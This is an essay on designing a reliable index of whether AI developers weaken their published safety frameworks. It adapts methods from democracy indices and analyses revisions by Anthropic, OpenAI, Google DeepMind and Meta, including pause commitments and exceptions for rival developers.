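# Building a reliable index of whether AI developers weaken their own safety commitments

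## What AI safety commitments are, and why democracy indices are a useful model

AI safety commitments are public statements by AI developers about what they will or will not do to keep their models from causing severe harm. Many are commitments to test models before release, for example to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Others are about protecting models from theft, or the conditions under which the company would hold a model back. Most of the important commitments are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

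Many statements in these documents, such as that a company "takes safety seriously", are too vague to check. The word "commitment" is therefore best kept for statements specific enough that someone could later check whether the developer kept them.

### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed this kind of policy, compared twelve companies' published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and only eight give conditions for halting development. The count records only whether an element is present, so a vague halting condition scores the same as a firm one.

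The second version of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes at length, shows how the parts fit together. It begins with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI tests its models against these descriptions. It may not release a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the model needs security controls during development. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. This last rule is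 a pause commitment, which is a commitment to stop training or withhold a model if required safeguards are not in place.

Companies differ in who decides whether safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. At the Korean firm Naver, the board or its risk committee decides. Cohere's chief executive has delegated the decision to the chief scientist.

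Thresholds also differ in form. Most companies describe theirs in words, whereas xAI and the coding company Magic use scores from standard tests. One of xAI's conditions for deployment is a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a test called MASK. Anyone with the test results can check whether a model meets this condition, which is an advantage over wording such as "sufficiently minimize". But precision alone does not make a commitment demanding, since a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time would pass.

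### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Four more joined later. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws and policies. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The same text allows their approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly.

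METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the published documents, named six signatories that had still produced no framework by the end of 2025, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. Even so, frameworks had become common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025. It adds that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

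California acted first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that have annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They may not make materially false statements about whether they are following the framework, and they must publish and justify material changes to it.

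New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the amended act as closely tracking the Californian law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect a year later. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

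The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of the most advanced models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way of meeting them. Companies may show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but those that sign the Code must adopt a framework that describes, among other things, who is responsible for overseeing and managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this duty in detail. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, which goes further than anything in the two American laws, but they draw up the risk tiers for that judgement themselves. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the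 maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

### The developer writes the rule, applies it and can change it

None of these laws specifies how strict a framework has to be. In California and New York, a developer must describe how it handles thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, and then do what it described. The developer writes the framework, its staff run most of the tests and judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its officers decide whether to change that threshold.

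The procedures METR collected for revising safety frameworks differ in how difficult they make revision. OpenAI changes its framework through its standard decision process, in which the chief executive has the final say. Anthropic's version 2.2, since replaced, required approval by the board in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The Meta framework that METR quotes allows revisions during a risk assessment. If a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario possible, Meta pauses and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it updates the framework with new scenarios and repeats the assessment.

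Safety commitments that companies can revise are probably better than fixed ones, because the science of testing models is young and a threshold that looked sensible in 2023 might now be pointless or too lax. Microsoft acknowledges in its framework that better methods could add requirements or remove the need for existing ones. But an outsider who sees a new version cannot easily tell whether the company has improved its methods or weakened its commitments, and the company has a strong incentive to present a weakening as an improvement.

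Legal duties may strengthen that incentive. From 2027, New York can fine a developer for breaking its framework. It has no comparable penalty for a developer that first softens the framework, publishes its reasons, and then follows the easier version, so long as the new text still covers the required topics. A developer's compliance, meaning whether it did what the version in force at the time required, could therefore look excellent even as the requirements shrink. A change weakens a commitment if it makes the commitment demand less, apply to less, or become easier to escape.

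In July 2026, a panel of seven experts grading companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. The panel found that Anthropic had done so by revising its policy that year. A good index of weakened commitments would need to confirm or refute that claim by a method others could repeat.

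### What the democracy indices do

Political scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of how to tell whether a country is becoming less democratic when the people in office write the laws, run the elections and describe both as fair. They call this decline democratic backsliding, and officeholders usually cause it step by step.

The best-known indices are V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity, and each gives a country a score for every year. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) asks experts on each country questions such as whether a national election was free and fair. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) reports that V-Dem recruits at least five experts per question and country, which came to about 22 experts per country in 2023. It counts 483 V-Dem indicators, each of which is a rated question or recorded fact that feeds an index. V-Dem's main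 indices run from 0 to 1. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, has analysts and outside experts score political rights and civil liberties in practice as well as in law. Its scale runs from 0 to 100, and it also sorts countries into "free", "partly free" and "not free". Polity's researchers apply written rules to a country's political institutions, chiefly how leaders come to power, what constrains them and how open political competition is. They score each country from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

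All of these indices depend on coders. A coder is a person, usually an expert, who turns evidence into a rating by following written instructions. The codebook contains those instructions, along with the questions and answer scales.

### How far the comparison carries

People disagree about what counts as democratic backsliding, as they do about what counts as weakening an AI safety commitment. Baron and colleagues describe researchers who count only damage to institutions and others who include the erosion of norms. Some require a worsening in at least two of three areas, and researchers also disagree on whether a failed attempt, such as an unsuccessful coup, counts. Someone measuring AI commitments faces nearly the same questions, such as whether a pause commitment has weakened if an executive speaks dismissively of it but it remains in the published text.

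Researchers agree that democratic backsliding is incremental, and much of it is legal. For example, a government may pass a law that reduces the powers of the courts or removes a limit on re-election. AI safety frameworks change similarly. Companies usually revise their frameworks rather than abandon them. A company may issue version 3 under the amendment procedure in version 2, and the change that matters may be a new condition in a single clause.

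Turkey's democracy ratings show how much an index's results can depend on the evidence it uses. Baron and colleagues compare V-Dem's ratings with an index that the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng built from observable facts such as election results and limits on executive power. After 2012, V-Dem's score for Turkey fell steeply, while the Little and Meng index stayed almost level through 2020. Baron and colleagues attribute the gap to events such as the violent repression of protests in 2013 and the mass arrests after the failed coup of 2016, which did not affect the kinds of facts that the Little and Meng index records. An index of AI commitments based only on published texts could miss a decline in the same way if a developer's conduct worsened but the wording did not change.

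Rated parties also tend to care about their ratings, which makes an index influential and gives people a reason to manipulate it. There is still little evidence that this is true of AI companies. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that the institute's survey was affecting companies' internal discussions, though he has an obvious interest in believing this. More reliable evidence is that five of the nine companies completed the survey, which had at first drawn little or no interest.

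The small number of AI companies limits the comparison with democracy indices. V-Dem covers some 180 countries, while only about a dozen companies have frameworks. A mistake about one country barely moves a global average, but with twelve companies, misreading one framework shifts the average by a twelfth of the error. A pattern across four companies might also be coincidence. However, one person can read a framework in an evening, so a single coder can rate every company, whereas no expert knows 180 countries well. Anyone who doubts a rating can also check it against the same text.

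Secrecy is the more serious obstacle. Much of a country's political life is at least partly visible to journalists, opposition parties and foreign observers, whereas a developer's tests and release decisions happen inside the company. Even under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests. Outsiders can therefore measure changes in wording far better than compliance, and an index that combined the two into one number would mix good evidence with poor evidence.

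### Four terms for judging a measurement

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. A framework's page count is exact but has almost no validity as a measure of strictness, because a longer framework can require less of a developer than a shorter one.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If two coders using the same codebook disagree about whether "sufficiently minimize the risk" is a checkable commitment or a statement of intent, the question they are answering has low reliability.

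Bias is error that tends to go in one direction. For example, coders who have just spent a month reading headlines about broken promises may mark every ambiguous edit to a framework as a weakening.

Random errors don't consistently push ratings in one direction. A tired coder might overlook an exception in one company's framework and rate it as stricter than it is, then miss a safeguard in another's and rate that one as laxer than it is.

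A simple equation relates the last two to a coder's rating:

rating = true value + bias + random error

Averaging the ratings of several coders reduces random error. If the coders' random errors are independent and of similar size, the typical random error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of coders, so four coders halve it and sixteen cut it to a quarter. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the coders share.

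## Deciding what counts as weakening

Averaging coders' ratings helps only if the coders are rating the same thing. Suppose one coder takes "weakening" to mean that a policy demands less of the company, and another takes it to mean that the company has become more dangerous. The average of their ratings measures neither, and adding more coders won't fix that.

The political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen reviewed the existing democracy indices in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002). They divided the work of building an index into three tasks. The first is conceptualisation, which means defining the concept and identifying its parts. The second is measurement, which means choosing indicators for those parts and writing rules for scoring them. The third is aggregation, which means combining the scores. They concluded that none of the indices they reviewed did all three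 satisfactorily.

Disputes about AI commitments tend to mix these tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 removed a pause commitment and added several duties to publish information. Some people called this a retreat and others an improvement, although they mostly agreed about what the document contained. They disagreed about what should count as weakening (conceptualisation) and how far a new duty to publish makes up for a lost duty to stop (aggregation).

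Munck and Verkuilen also warned against including too much in a concept. If a definition of democracy includes having a market economy, nobody can use the resulting index to find out whether markets help democracy. For the same reason, it is better to define weakening by what the published text requires, and to leave the consequences for separate study. If "weakening" meant "a change that makes catastrophe more likely", nobody could use the index to study whether weaker commitments lead to more harm. Coders would also have to settle some of the hardest questions in AI safety before they could rate a clause.

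### A test that two people can apply

To apply the definition of weakening consistently (a commitment demands less, applies to less or is easier to escape), coders can take a list of situations that a developer might plausibly face and ask what each version of the text allows in each situation. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the old text allows in situation s, and B(s) the set that the new text allows. Then:

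- The change is a weakening if B(s) contains everything in A(s) for every situation on the list, and something more for at least one.
- It is a strengthening if the reverse holds.
- It is mixed if the new text allows something the old one forbade and also forbids something the old one allowed.

Suppose a company that used to test every model before release now promises to test only models above a certain size. This is a weakening because the company may now release a small model untested, even though nothing has changed for large ones. If the company also promises to bring in outside testers for the large models, the change is mixed. Coders should record both parts and let the people who combine the scores decide which matters more.

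The index's designers should fix the list of situations in advance and use the same one for every company. Otherwise a coder who dislikes a company can always think of some odd circumstance in which the new wording allows more than the old.

### Changing a rule, breaking it and reinterpreting it

Gallagher (2026), in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, presents cases logged by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. She sorts the cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. These need different kinds of evidence, though people often call them all "backtracking". Anyone can find a changed rule by comparing two documents. Showing that a company broke a rule takes facts about its conduct, and showing evasion requires judging what the rule's words could reasonably mean.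 "Reinterpretation" is a better name for evasion in a codebook, because it doesn't assume bad faith.

Coders can distinguish revisions, breaches and reinterpretations by asking whether the text changed and whether the developer's conduct fit the text in force at the time. The developer complied if its conduct fits every reasonable reading of that text, and breached the rule if it fits none. If the conduct fits only some readings and the developer relies on a permissive one, coders should record a reinterpretation.

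One episode can receive more than one code. In an October 2024 entry that remains on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It described the definition of the interval as ambiguous and extended the interval to six months in the new version of the policy. The entry therefore contains a small apparent breach, an appeal to ambiguity, and a loosened rule. Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better tests and that the risk was minimal, which is plausible. But the codes would be the same if the tests had been three months late, so coders need to record the size of a breach as well as its type.

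OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is a harder case. This coding model, released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

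Coders could settle this by reading the framework as it stood before the release, without seeing OpenAI's defence or its critics' replies. The right code would be a breach if nearly all of them independently arrived at the strict reading, and a reinterpretation if they split. The agreement between Mowshowitz and Adler is weaker evidence because both knew about the controversy when they read the text.

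Coders shouldn't defer to a company on what its words mean. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the company's chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on any unintended ambiguity. A company needs someone to make such decisions, but an index that accepted them would hardly ever find a breach.

The dispute about Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think is mainly about facts. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of this reasoning mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations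 applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations before launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher took this to suggest that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

The jump in the score looks like a material increase on almost any reading. But the wording Gallagher quotes is a duty to evaluate, and she had asked about publication. If Google ran suitable tests before the launch, it may have met that duty while giving a misleading answer about the model. Outsiders can't tell whether it ran them, so the right code is "undetermined", with a note of the missing fact. Without that code, coders would tend to guess, probably based on their general opinion of Google.

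### Six dimensions of a change in the text

When the text itself has changed, an overall rating of "weaker" or "stronger" loses too much detail. Coders should compare the two versions on six dimensions and score each as minus, zero, plus or "direction unclear". Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, partly because it documents its changes unusually well. They are taken from the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists changes back to 2023.

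| Dimension | What the coder asks | Example of a minus |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What must the developer do? | Anthropic, October 2024: drops a fixed safety margin from its testing rules |
| Coverage | Which models, uses and threats does the rule apply to? | Anthropic, May 2025: excludes more kinds of insider from its security standard |
| Trigger | What sets off the duty? | Anthropic, February 2026: removes the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research |
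| Firmness | How strongly does the wording bind? | Google DeepMind, February 2025: "would" pause becomes "may" |
| Exceptions | When may the developer set the rule aside? | OpenAI, April 2025: adds a clause about rivals' releases |
| Checking | Who can verify that the developer kept the rule? | Anthropic, July 2026: guarantees full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

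Judging how firm a commitment is requires close attention to its wording. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that it "will publish" a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also wrote that it "will work toward" regular outside review of those reports, and that it "will strive to avoid" lowering its published safety goals just because it cannot meet them. All three phrases contain "will", but only the first is a commitment that someone could later find broken.

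Some changes are still hard to code with these dimensions, such as when a company drops a rule because the rule was a mistake. Anthropic's first policy required tests to leave a sixfold "buffer" of further scaling between current models and a dangerous capability. It dropped that figure in October 2024 because, it said, the science of testing could not support such precise predictions, and it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. The reason is probably sound. Coders should still record a minus on the requirement, because the company is now allowed to do something it previously was not. They should record the reason in a separate field, noting whether the company published one, whether outsiders can check it, and whether anything else now serves the rule's purpose. Users of the index can then set aside the well-justified changes. If coders could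 cancel a minus whenever they found the explanation persuasive, companies could improve their scores by writing better explanations. The same issue arises in democracy indices when a government abolishes a corrupt court. The reform may be wise, but it still removes a constraint on the government.

When a company replaces a vague rule with a precise one that may be weaker, coders should first write down the strictest and most lenient reasonable readings of the old rule. The change is a weakening if the new rule is weaker than the most lenient reading, and a strengthening if it is stricter than the strictest. If the new rule falls between the two, the direction is unclear, but the gain in precision is worth recording.

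One example is the security standard in Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the package of safeguards the company requires for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Before May 2025, the text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. The natural reading of the old text therefore covered a skilled employee acting alone, and no reading of the new text does. This change narrowed the standard, even though some people had already thought it didn't cover such employees.

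A company can also replace a promise to act with a promise to disclose. Coders should record this as two changes, a minus for the duty removed and a plus for the duty added. Unlike a duty to stop, a duty to publish does not directly limit what the company may do, only what it may conceal. Any further effect depends on how employees, customers and governments react to what they read.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

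In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The detailed procedure covered models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. If those weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic made the general commitment and promised to specify safeguards before training or deploying a model with those capabilities.

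A footnote also stated that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how this exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely. The second version extended it to any developer who passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

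In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It presents most of the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It replaces the old structure with Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is proceeding, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are "not hard commitments". An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic will still delay development or deployment of a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

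The table below applies the situation test to a model that advanced, at a time when Anthropic does not yet have adequate safeguards.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Must hold back | Must delay for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all relevant rivals have contained the risk | Must hold back until it meets its own standard | Must delay until it matches the rivals |
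| A rival passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its standard, with public acknowledgement | May proceed, with a Risk Report |
| Evidence about rivals is mixed or missing | Must hold back | May proceed, with a Risk Report |

The last row matters most. Karnofsky is right that the old commitment always had an escape clause. But under version 2.2 Anthropic had to hold back unless it could point to a reckless rival, whereas under version 3.0 it may go ahead unless it has clear evidence that it leads or that its rivals are careful. Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it won't have enough information to tell whether either is true. The two versions are therefore likely to differ often, and the pause commitment is weaker even if everything Karnofsky says about its history is true.

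Other parts of version 3.0 deserve a plus. The Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. But outside review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and is also heavily redacted. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The weakening concerns what it will do about more capable future models.

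### The arguments over version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version when announcing it. Tests could no longer show that the risks from its models were low, but couldn't show that they were high either, which made it difficult to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was blunter in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models.

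Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the old rule distorted the evidence about what models could do. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, at enormous cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he expects people to write more honest reports when a finding of high risk doesn't automatically force the company to stop. He also argues that a good target is ambitious but achievable, and that the company could not have achieved security against the best-resourced states in the time available without pausing, possibly for years.

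Some evidence supports his account of the pressure. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its newest model did not cross the lower threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then removed that threshold, so critics could equally argue that the rule disappeared just as it was about to apply. Both interpretations need some care, because crossing the lower threshold would have required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals, but would not in itself have required a pause.

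Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since defended the general position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Many of the critics replied in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, which is very different from removing the rule that required stopping in case of danger. Some people, the commenter added, had made career decisions because of that rule. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly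 few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Williams and Freund take a middle position. They think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pause commitment was binding, but they prefer an honest admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

These positions imply different definitions of weakening, and each definition gives version 3.0 a different code:

- Karnofsky wants people to ask whether a change is good "on the merits", without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. By that standard the rewrite is an improvement.
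- Critics who point to what employees told them are measuring against what the public reasonably understood. By that standard it is a broken promise and a severe weakening.
- One LessWrong commenter argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Taken literally, this means that there was never a pause commitment to weaken, and the code is zero.
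- On the published text, the pause commitment gets a minus and disclosure gets a plus.

The last definition is best for an index. Coders can't verify private conversations, and they would have to agree about the politics of AI to rate the change on its merits. Relying on the text isn't lenient on Anthropic, since the company described the policy as a public commitment in the policy itself. The third definition would also leave very little to measure, because almost every company can revise its framework.

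Anthropic says it rejected another option. It had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels, so it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. The pause commitment would have stayed in the document, and a simple count of which frameworks contain one would have shown no change. Coders need to record a minus in that case too, or a developer that quietly weakens a commitment will score better than one that openly removes it.

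### Exceptions for reckless rivals

Other companies have made their commitments depend on what their rivals do. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it reduce its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

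This clause counts as a minus on exceptions. It is tighter than the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 in that it requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the rival, though OpenAI judges whether it has met its own conditions. The minus is dated to April 2025, when the clause appeared. OpenAI would still be complying with its framework if it used the clause, so someone who looked only for breaches would miss the change.

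Google DeepMind's wording became less firm. In its first framework, in May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the right protections were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols to keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. In the February 2025 version, its response "may involve" a hold. The earlier wording already allowed an alternative to stopping, so the commitment weakened less than the change of verb suggests. DeepMind also added that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, which counts as a minus on exceptions.

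Meta uses firmer language in its 2025 framework, which commits it to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level and not to release one that reaches "high". But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. If a rival's model already made the same scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model was not critical and that it no longer had to stop. A coder who looked only for an exceptions clause would miss this, because the exception is in the definition of "critical". A coder using the list of situations would find it, as long as the list includes a rival releasing a dangerous model first.

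Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If they are right, a company may be unable to keep a commitment that doesn't account for what its rivals do. That would help explain why companies add these exceptions, but it would not change how the exceptions are coded.

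The Future of Life Institute's panel claimed that four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The texts support this claim for Anthropic. They support a more limited claim for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose wording became weaker in early 2025, although OpenAI kept its duty to halt development at the Critical level. Meta's 2025 framework can't settle the question on its own, because identifying a weakening requires comparing two versions.

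### Recording improvements and costly restraint

A log that records only weakenings can only show decline. A company that published a detailed framework and revised it often would collect more entries than one that published a vague page and never changed it. Coders therefore need to look for improvements as carefully as for weakenings.

Anthropic's revisions after version 3.0 strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which is a plus on checking. It also stated explicitly that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. That change should get a zero, since no version had forbidden Anthropic from being more careful than its rules required. In July, Anthropic reduced the guaranteed readership of the unredacted reports, as the table above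 shows, but also required itself to disclose when it had made redactions.

The index should treat conduct the same way. When a developer follows a rule even though doing so is difficult, that is much better evidence that the rule constrains it than a year in which the rule never applied. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it could not show that the risk was high. Under its policy, that uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards. According to Karnofsky, the work involved many parts of the business and included dealing with customers whose legitimate requests the new filters blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. He helped design it, so he isn't neutral, but the safeguards are public.

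Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 were also costly, though it is less clear that any rule required them. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Coders should record the decision as costly compliance if those standards came from the Preparedness Framework, and as voluntary restraint if they were internal standards that OpenAI could have waived without breaking any published commitment.

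In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic did not base it on either of the situations in which the current policy requires one, so it too was voluntary restraint. Its benefit is hard to estimate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Coders should record the six weeks, which outsiders may be able to check, and leave others to estimate the effect on risk.

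Voluntary restraint should not raise the score for a commitment. Anthropic held back a training run nine months after it removed its general promise to do so, but the delay does not oblige it to hold back the next one. Still, leaving the episode out would misrepresent how the company behaves. The codebook should therefore separately record what the text requires, whether the developer complied, and what it did beyond its obligations.

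## Collecting every version of every policy

To rate a change, coders need the old text, the new text and the dates each applied. Companies don't reliably keep this record. They overwrite web pages, move files, and sometimes publish a new policy without listing everything that changed. Anyone building an index therefore has to build an archive first. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix, because coders can't recover a version that nobody saved.

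### The unit and the documents

Each row in the archive should record one commitment in one dated version of one document. A whole policy is too large a unit because a single revision can loosen one rule and tighten another. Each commitment needs an identifier that stays the same across versions, even if the company rewords the commitment or moves it to another page. If a company promises in version 1 to test its models every three months, and in version 2 to test them every six months, the archive holds two rows with the same identifier. If version 3 contains no such promise, the archive still needs a third row, marked "absent", to record the removal.

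Each row should hold the exact wording, a link to the saved file, and three dates: when the version took effect, when the company published it, and when the archive first captured it. These dates can differ by weeks. For example, Anthropic put a new policy on reporting breaches of its framework into effect internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March.

Companies also make commitments outside their safety frameworks:

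- **System cards and other launch documents.** A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. An archive of frameworks alone could easily miss that.
- **Usage policies and rules for model behaviour.** In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and through its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Coders who see only the framework will record a deletion and won't know what replaced it.
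- **Executives' pledges.** As Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Dario Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, and the current version was still 3.4, from July. The pledge was public and specific, but it wasn't part of the policy.
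- **Documents written for regulators.** Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice.

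Pledges need a stricter entry rule than formal policies, or the archive will fill up with remarks from interviews. A reasonable rule is to include a pledge only if an executive made it on the company's behalf, in writing or on a recording, and it is specific enough to check. Every row should also show the type of source document, so that users who distrust essays can exclude them.

### Which companies enter and leave

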